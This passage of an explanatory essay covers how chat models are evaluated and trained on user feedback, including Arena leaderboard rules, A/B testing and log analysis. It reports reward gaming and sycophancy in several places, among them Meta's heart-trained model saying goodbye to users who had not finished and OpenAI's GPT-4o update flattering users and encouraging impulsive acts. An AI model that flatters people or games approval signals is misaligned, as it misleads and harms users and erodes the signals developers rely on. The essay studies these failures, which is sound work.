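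The simulation uses numbers chosen to make the problem visible, so it doesn't show how large the error on Arena was. But the mix of requests on Arena did change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The score of a model that was good at Russian but retired early would understate how well it would do now.

### What Arena changed

Arena revised its rules within a month of the critique. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 27 May, stated explicitly that all developers could test multiple variants. If a developer had tested more than 10 at once, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised a public list of retired models. In September 2025, Arena extended the label to every model it had tested anonymously before release, and it now calls such scores "preliminary".

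Arena also has a rule that covers cases like the Maverick episode. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires a company that wants a model ranked before public launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit the number each developer could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. With a standard error of 8 points, that limit would reduce the expected excess from 16 points to about 7. Arena's current policy has no fixed limit, and Arena still shares the scores of unreleased models only with their developers. Readers can tell from the "preliminary" label that a score may fall, but not whether the model was the best of two variants or of 27.

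Arena has also become less open about its votes. In its May 2025 policy, it promised that from July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. The 2026 policies mention only "a fraction of the data".

### False votes

A dishonest developer or its supporters could also try to move a ranking with votes that don't reflect their real preferences. Researchers have added simulated votes to stored ones to estimate how many it would take.

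- In January 2025, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimated that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank in a record of about 1.7 million.
- *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) put the cost of moving a model by one place at under 1,000 votes, and of moving it by up to four places at rarely more than 5,000.
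- Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that a gain of two or three places in a set of about 100,000 votes took less than 2% of the total.

These numbers are small because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores, as in Huang and colleagues' test of removing votes. Moving a model from the middle of the table to the top is much harder.

The estimates don't apply directly to Arena today. A model's rank is harder to change when the model has many votes, and the text leaderboard now uses about 9.2 million votes. A simulation may also assume that false votes get past Arena's defences. The site filters out anomalous voters, blocks automated traffic and limits the number of votes from one network address per day. Outsiders can't tell how many false votes these measures miss.

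### Arena's paying customers

Arena began as a university project but now earns some of its money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched a paid service for AI developers and other businesses. According to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, customers get detailed evaluations based on user feedback, samples of that feedback and guaranteed delivery times.

In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that annualised revenue from the service had passed $30 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had reached $100 million by June. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue could fall quickly if a few large developers ran fewer tests. A TechCrunch podcast episode with two of Arena's founders, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, raises the question of whether taking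 money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest.

Arena's paid evaluation service creates a conflict of interest, because Arena has a financial reason to keep its customers happy. That doesn't mean it has changed a ranking to please them. Singh and colleagues' critique came out before the paid service existed, so its findings are not evidence about the effect of payments. Arena promises to evaluate every model by the same method whether or not its developer pays. It has a strong reason to keep that promise, since few companies would pay for evaluations from a site whose rankings nobody trusted.

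Arena also decides which models to pair, which votes to discard and when to retire a model. Outsiders need the full voting record to check whether these decisions favour Arena's customers.

Wealthier companies could gain an advantage in the ranking even if Arena scores every model fairly. A company that pays for more evaluations learns more about what Arena's users ask and prefer, and can use that knowledge to train its next model. Arena offers flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open-weight models, which should reduce this advantage, but the largest companies can still afford the most feedback.

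## What a chat service learns from its own traffic

Most people who use a chat service only want an answer, unlike Arena's visitors, who know they are judging models. The company that runs the service can still learn from its users by recording what they type, what they click and whether they come back.

### What an operator can record

| Signal | What it may indicate | One way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
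| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user judged the reply good or bad | Few people rate, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed |
| Choice between two replies | The user preferred one of them | A user in a hurry may pick one without reading both |
| Regenerated reply | The first reply was unsatisfactory | The user may want several versions of a poem to choose from |
| Copied reply | The reply was useful | The user may be pasting it elsewhere to check it |
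| Complaint or correction in the next message | The reply missed something | The user may have left out a requirement |
| Completed task | The user got something done | The user may have sent off the wrong form |
| Return visit | The service was worth using again | The first answer may not have solved the problem |

Ratings are the most direct of these signals, but they are scarce. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. The 372 programmers in their sample rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Asking for ratings produces more of them, but they may hardly vary. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, report that when Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, asked users to rate 5% of replies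 from one to four stars, 84.3% of the ratings were four stars.

An operator can combine several signals to find conversations that went wrong. *TRACE* (2026) gives explicit signals a weight of 1 and implicit ones, such as rephrasing a question or abruptly changing the subject, a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. It counts abruptly ending a session as an explicit signal, with the same weight as a thumbs-down. That weight seems too high, since satisfied users also leave.

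### How an A/B test works

An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a service and compares the results. Without random assignment, the people who try a new version may differ from those who keep the old one, or may ask about different things.

Suppose 70% of rated replies get a thumbs-up, and a company wants to know whether a new version raises this to 71%. The number of rated replies it needs for each version is about

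*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.70 and *p*₂ is 0.71. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 32,600 rated replies per version. If users rate 1% of replies, each version has to produce about 3.3 million of them. At the Google programmers' rate of 0.6%, it would take 5.4 million. A rise to 72% would need only about 8,100 ratings per version.

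The formula treats every rating as independent, but ratings by the same user are correlated because some people rate generously and others harshly. If each user gives *m* ratings with a correlation of *ρ*, the sample must be 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large. With five ratings per user and a correlation of 0.2, the required sample rises from 32,600 ratings to about 58,700.

Even in a large sample, a rise in the share of positive ratings doesn't guarantee that the replies have improved. Suppose users are satisfied with 90% of replies, and give a thumbs-up to 0.7% of those and a thumbs-down to 2.7% of the others. Per 100 replies, that makes 0.63 positive ratings and 0.27 negative ones, so 70% of ratings are positive even though 90% of replies were satisfactory. The company then adds a form that asks people to explain each thumbs-down. A few annoyed users skip the rating to avoid the form, and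 the share of unsatisfactory replies that get a thumbs-down falls from 2.7% to 2.57%. The positive share of ratings rises to 71% without any change in the replies.

Even a real improvement in ratings can be undesirable, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, which had done well in A/B tests. Companies can also randomise whole agent sessions, though defining success for a session is harder than counting thumbs-up ratings.

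### Conversation length and return visits

Chai's experiments, an early published example of A/B tests on a chatbot, measured retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a second model picked the one to show. Irvine and colleagues trained three versions of this second model. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and the third whether both would happen. They gave each version its own group of new users for 30 days, and a control group got the chatbot without any selection. The table shows the change relative to the control group.

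| What the selecting model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. A company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the first version, which did least to bring people back. One plausible reason for the mismatch is that a reply can keep someone talking by provoking or confusing them.

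The experiments also showed that results can depend on more than the content of the replies. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. If a stronger model is also slower, an A/B test measures the two effects together. The combined result is useful to a company deciding what to release, but it is a poor measure of the model's capability.

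Retention is a better measure for an entertainment app than for a legal adviser. A tenant who settles her dispute after one conversation may have no reason to return for months. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, acknowledges that retention may not match what a company cares about and adds a measure of the time users spend in the app. Time can also mislead. In Nam and colleagues' data, conversations in which programmers expressed annoyance averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for happy ones and 4 for neutral ones. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that selecting replies for conversation length tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Selecting for joy as well as length cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

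### Feedback inside the conversation

People who never press a rating button often say what they think in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) count a message as negative feedback if it rephrases a request, points out a mistake with or without a correction, or asks for something the reply left out. They labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs from a free chat service whose users agreed to share them. In 30 of the 34, the user's second message contained feedback, most of it negative. The sample is small, and conversations that end after one reply can't contain such feedback.

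Nam and colleagues looked for emotion, so they found a signal in only about 8% of turns. A language model labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues would count "Could you label the y-axis?" as feedback, but Nam and colleagues' method would probably label it neutral. Any figure for how often users give implicit feedback therefore depends heavily on the definition.

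Automatic detection also introduces errors. The sentiment labels in the Google study matched human labels 75% of the time, after the researchers dealt with pasted error messages that the model mistook for anger. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback in full conversations. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages that contained feedback.

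People outside a conversation can also misjudge how the user felt. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, avoided this by using 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of user messages followed such a reply. The researchers scored detectors of this dissatisfaction by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that are correct, averaged over strict and loose settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best detector reached 33.2%, so on average about two in three of its flags were false alarms. Some dissatisfaction was visible only as a change in the user's behaviour, as when a user who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop replied only "SHORTER".

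Liu and colleagues found that some users give positive feedback when a model complies with a harmful request, often to encourage it to go further. In conversations from Arena's site, the prompts that led to positive feedback were lower in quality than average and slightly more toxic.

Complaints can still identify real faults, including ones that an LLM judge misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and had models revise them with and without a simulated complaint. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. An LLM judge that did not see the complaint then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the error. For the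 large model's revisions, the judge picked the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time.

Real complaints also helped, raising the large model's rate from 70% to 89%. That result is less certain, because the automatic check of whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human reviewer. Many real complaints also reflect one person's needs. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it must be vegan, the request is fair, but the first recipe wasn't a bad answer. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to everyone who might ask the same thing.

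### Analysing logs without reading them

Services receive far too many conversations for people to read, and many are private. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in its logs without showing staff the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises what the user wanted from each conversation and leaves out private details.
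2. The system groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. An audit using 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies attacks that try to extract private information from such descriptions.

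Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from its chat service Claude and found that the largest category was building web and mobile apps, at just over 10%. Smaller groups included dream interpretation and running tabletop role-playing games. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar automatic method to about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. By mid-2025, about 29% of use was for practical guidance, about 24% for writing and about 24% for looking up information. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages over the whole study period, and by June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

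Coding makes up a quarter of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, about six times its share of ChatGPT messages. But the ChatGPT sample leaves out business accounts and coding tools that use OpenAI's models directly, and a rare task can matter more than a common one. Logs are better for finding what a benchmark omits than for deciding how much weight each task deserves. For example, the tenant's request for advice on her own situation falls in the largest category of ChatGPT messages, but few widely used fixed tests contain anything like it.

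Chatterji and colleagues also had a model judge the quality of each interaction, showing it the next two messages in the conversation as well as the earlier ones. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one by mid-2025. In Google's coding assistant, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. This difference doesn't mean ChatGPT was far better, because the studies used different classifiers and technical help was among ChatGPT's lowest-rated uses. Programmers also have to explain what went wrong to get a better answer, but they can move on without replying when the code works.

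### Problems that nobody thought to test for

Some problems are visible only across many conversations. Clio found a large group of conversations in which different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam, which Anthropic shut down. Clio also found that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A benchmark could have included either case only if a tester had thought of it.

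Real use can also reveal unexpected problems that emerge over long conversations, which tests made up of single questions cannot find. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to early users, some of whom soon published long exchanges in which it became hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to repetitive replies or a tone the company had not intended, and it temporarily limited sessions to five turns.

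### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users can also notice when an existing product gets worse. In March 2026, people began complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, which did not affect the underlying models.

| Change | In effect | What users experienced |
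|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster replies that seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| New instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Each change affected different users at different times. Someone working on 1 April might have encountered one fault, both or neither, depending on their settings and whether they had taken a long break. Together, the changes looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the faults.

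The evaluations failed for a different reason each time. They measured the first change reasonably well, showing slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged which of the two its users cared about more. Users' behaviour would also have misled the company, because people often keep a default whether or not they like it. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the alternative more visible, although many told the company they would prefer a higher default.

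The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude had less and less memory of why it had made its earlier decisions. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The company called this a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the postmortem, counted 11 such sessions open on his own computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. He is only one heavy user, but tests that always start a new session would miss most of his use.

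For the third change, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. An offline evaluation could detect this fault, but Anthropic had not run the right one before the release.

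The number of complaints suggested that something was wrong, but finding the causes took detailed reports. Anthropic credited people who had sent specific feedback through the product or posted reproducible examples. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation well, although the postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's analysis.

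### The faults of 2025

Anthropic had missed a similar set of problems the previous summer. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, describes faults in the systems that run its models. One put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies, and another sometimes discarded the most probable next word. The third sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests.

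The A/B formula shows why the early reports were so hard to interpret. Suppose a misdirected request cut the chance of a thumbs-up from 70% to 40%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall share of positive ratings would fall by only 0.24 points, and detecting the fall would take about 570,000 ratings from before the fault and as many from after. With 16% affected, the share would fall by 4.8 points, and about 1,500 ratings from each period would be enough. A fault can therefore make the service much worse for a few people while barely changing the average. These were often the same people each time, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

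Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because the results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Besides affecting an average, a report or a thumbs-down therefore made it easier for engineers to look at what had happened.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and did not affect the API, so even a sensitive test through the API would have missed them. Anthropic then promised to have more employees use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the instructions, and to release risky changes gradually.

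Both cases show that complaints can reveal faults that evaluations miss, but they don't show how often complaints are right. Companies rarely publish a postmortem when users complain and nothing turns out to be wrong. Chen and colleagues found on Arena that people can also become less satisfied with a model that hasn't changed.

### What traffic hides

Most users never rate anything, and some work runs with no user watching. A programmer quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a live session but may go unnoticed in an automated process until three tasks later.

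A service can look better simply because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 70 of 100 users are satisfied and half of the other 30 give up. Satisfaction among those who remain is 70 out of 85, or 82%, although nothing has improved. Nam and colleagues found that programmers who expressed more negative feelings were less likely to return the following month, but the correlation was only 0.15. Log studies can also leave out users and conversations for other reasons. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, closed accounts, logged-out users and anyone who had opted out of sharing data for training, so their results don't include embarrassing or upsetting conversations that users deleted.

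Harm can also appear long after a conversation ends. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million Claude conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average.

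Ratings were well below average when users had already acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then come back to say it didn't sound like them. The researchers could see this regret only because users mentioned it in the same conversation. If they had realised a week later, or told a friend instead, the log would have contained only their initial approval. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

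The researchers relied on a model to classify the conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so they can't tell which reply a user liked. Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. One possible explanation is that users had fewer simple failures to report as the models improved, so other kinds of conversation made up a larger share of the ratings.

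Users can't report an error they haven't noticed. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) advises systems that learn from their users to trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. A programmer can often check code by running it. The tenant may not find out that Claude or ChatGPT gave her the wrong deadline until she has missed it. The service may have recorded only a short conversation that ended with her thanks.

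## What happens when user feedback is used for training

If the company trains on its users' reactions, the tenant's thanks for a wrong deadline may make the next version of the model slightly more likely to confidently give other people wrong deadlines.

### The training loop

Companies that train on user feedback repeat roughly the same steps:

1. They collect conversations with the current model, along with ratings, follow-up messages and other reactions.
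2. They infer which replies were good. A thumbs-up needs little interpretation, but a complaint in the next message usually needs a language model to detect it.
3. They turn these judgments into a reward signal, often through a reward model, which can also score replies that nobody has rated.
4. They retrain the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
5. They test the new version with offline evaluations and often with an A/B test on some of their users.
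6. They release it, and its conversations supply the data for the next round.

One user who approves of a bad reply does little harm, but a reward model trained on many such mistakes will give high scores to the same kind of reply in every conversation.

A company can also select for approval without training on it, by building several candidates and releasing the one with the best ratings. Meta had the opportunity to do this when it tested 27 variants on Arena.

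### Why a training target is weaker evidence

Suppose a company does not train its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the share of thumbs-up ratings rises after 70% of the updates that improve the model and 20% of those that don't. If half of all updates improve the model, there is a 78% chance that an update followed by a rise is an improvement.

The company then starts training on the ratings. Now the share rises after 95% of real improvements and after 80% of other updates, because training makes replies more pleasing to users whether or not it makes them better. A rise now means only a 54% chance of a real improvement. A higher rating is good evidence of improvement only if the rating would have been unlikely to rise otherwise. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general and is often called Goodhart's law.

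The ratings still have some use, since it would be a clear warning if they fell after the company trained on them. But to show that the model has improved, the company needs a measure it did not train on, such as an answer key or the judgment of experts who check the facts.

### How much weight approval can have

Companies usually combine several reward signals, so the result depends on their weights. Take two possible replies to the same message. The accurate one scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval. The flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.95 for approval. If approval has weight *w*, the total reward is

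(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

| Weight on approval | Accurate reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.705 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.775 |

Training favours flattery when approval has more than 40% of the weight. This threshold is the gap in quality divided by the sum of the gaps in quality and approval, or 0.3/(0.3 + 0.45). Training can favour milder flattery at a much lower weight. If the flattering reply scored 0.8 for quality and still 0.95 for approval, the threshold would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%.

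Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, so training changes how often it gives each reply and may never eliminate either. Under a common form of this penalty, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by *e*^(*Δ*/*β*), where *Δ* is that reply's total reward minus the other's and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gave the two replies equally often and *β* is 0.05. After training, it would flatter the user 18% of the time if approval had 30% of the weight, and 82% of the time if approval had 50%.

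### Meta's test with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested giving user feedback different weights in training. People using the Meta AI chatbot could add a heart to a reply, and did so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a Llama model, changing the weight on hearts while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared the versions on real users in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version.

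| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

"Bye" became more common in responses because people often used a heart to end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone.

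The 28% gain (margin of error about 19% to 37%) is too large to be chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain. Its margin runs from 0.7% to 18.7% even if every prompt is independent, and reactions from the same person probably are not. In any case, the live test measured the same reaction the researchers had trained for. The helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model based on annotators' judgments, fell as hearts increased, and so did safety scores. Han and colleagues still summarise the results as more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

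They had good reason to trust their reward model to predict hearts. For ten earlier models, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. But they had not trained any of those ten directly on hearts. Predicting hearts well is also different from measuring quality, and the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

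OpenAI made a similar mistake on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update.

OpenAI was already using several reward signals for whether replies were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, among other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the two-reply example, this would correspond to raising the weight on approval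 without changing either reply's scores.

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Method | Result before release | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour | No test in the release process measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Nothing that stopped the release | They looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, not for harm from agreeing with ordinary ones |
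| A/B tests | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | Ratings and usage did not show whether people liked it because it flattered them |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |

OpenAI trusted the update's good metrics over its testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B result deserved less trust than it got, because the test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings. A favourable result was therefore likely even if the replies were no better. The testers' doubts did not depend on those ratings and proved correct this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often such doubts are false alarms.

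The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised several changes:

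- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

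### What later reporting added

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT down to a handful and tested them on users. Users rated one version, known internally as HH, higher than the others and were more likely to return to it daily.

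The report describes the warnings more specifically than OpenAI does. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's post says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy outside the formal tests, but the report makes it harder to believe that the company had only a vague feeling that something was wrong.

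Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams traced the sycophancy to a single mistake, giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. The company's post instead suggests that several changes, including the new thumbs signal, may have caused it in combination. Neither account describes a version retrained without the thumbs signal but with everything else unchanged, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

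After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Users had publicly complained about HH within days because it was so much worse than what they were used to. GG's milder flattery drew less attention, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT that spring and summer.

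In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. These allegations go further than the published accounts, which show that OpenAI let ratings and return visits outweigh its testers' warnings, but not that it set out to build a sycophantic model.

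### Learning from stored conversations

Training on real conversations can also make models better, as Meta showed with BlenderBot 3 in 2023. Paid evaluators rated its successor higher, so the result did not depend on the reward model used in training. Xu and colleagues also compared several ways of using the data on a smaller version of the bot. They automatically measured the share of replies that the reward model rated as good and how closely the replies matched ones written by lab members.

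Training directly on users' thumbs ratings raised the first measure from 83.3% to 85.1% but lowered the second from 16.5 to 15.2. Using a reward model to label all the bot's replies, including those nobody had rated, raised both measures, to 90.4% and 17.5. The second measure matters more here because the reward model that judged the results had also supplied the training labels.

Paid annotations improved that reward model more than user reactions did. The model agreed with annotators' judgments 80.7% of the time when trained on some 94,000 user reactions, 88.8% when trained on about 23,000 paid annotations, and 89.2% when trained on both. The comparison favours the paid data because annotators also supplied the correct answers used to score the model, but it suggests that user reactions added little once Meta had paid for better labels.

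Later researchers have tried to train models on what users write instead of what they click. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta used the WildChat logs, in which about 27% of user messages repeated or refined a request and gave some feedback. They had a small Llama model revise its reply in line with the user's message, then trained it to give replies more like the revision than the original.

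An LLM judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. Training raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%, but a control model trained on new replies written without the user's feedback won 46.3%. About 14 of the 19.5 percentage points gained therefore came from the rest of the training procedure, and about six came from the users' feedback.

Ten participants each judged 50 turns and preferred the trained model to the original 72.6% of the time, a useful but small independent check that training had improved it. Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks with answer keys rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. For that experiment, however, they simulated the users by taking 10,000 incorrect maths solutions in which people had already marked the faulty steps and adding messages that pointed out where the mistakes were. The result shows that accurate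 complaints can teach a model to reason better, but the experiment didn't test whether ordinary users' complaints are accurate enough.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the need for a separate reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. Their method calculates how probable each fragment of the original reply was, then how probable it would have been if the model had already seen the complaint:

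signal for a fragment = log(probability with the complaint) − log(probability without it)

The extra words become less probable when the complaint is added to the model's context, so their signal is negative and training makes them rarer. The "yes" stays as probable or becomes more so. If the user's next message is about something else, adding it barely changes the probabilities, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

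Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, were all positive but mostly small.

| Test | Before | After | After training on unselected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (LLM judge) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (program checks whether the model followed instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts (LLM judge) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
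| MMLU-Pro (answer key) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The tests were independent of the training signal, so even modest gains are some evidence of improvement. But IFEval has only about 500 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points is five or six prompts and could be chance. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. Training on a selection of conversations rich in feedback, about 3% of WildChat, gave better results than training on a random sample, which lowered two of the four scores.

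### Cursor's training on live coding feedback

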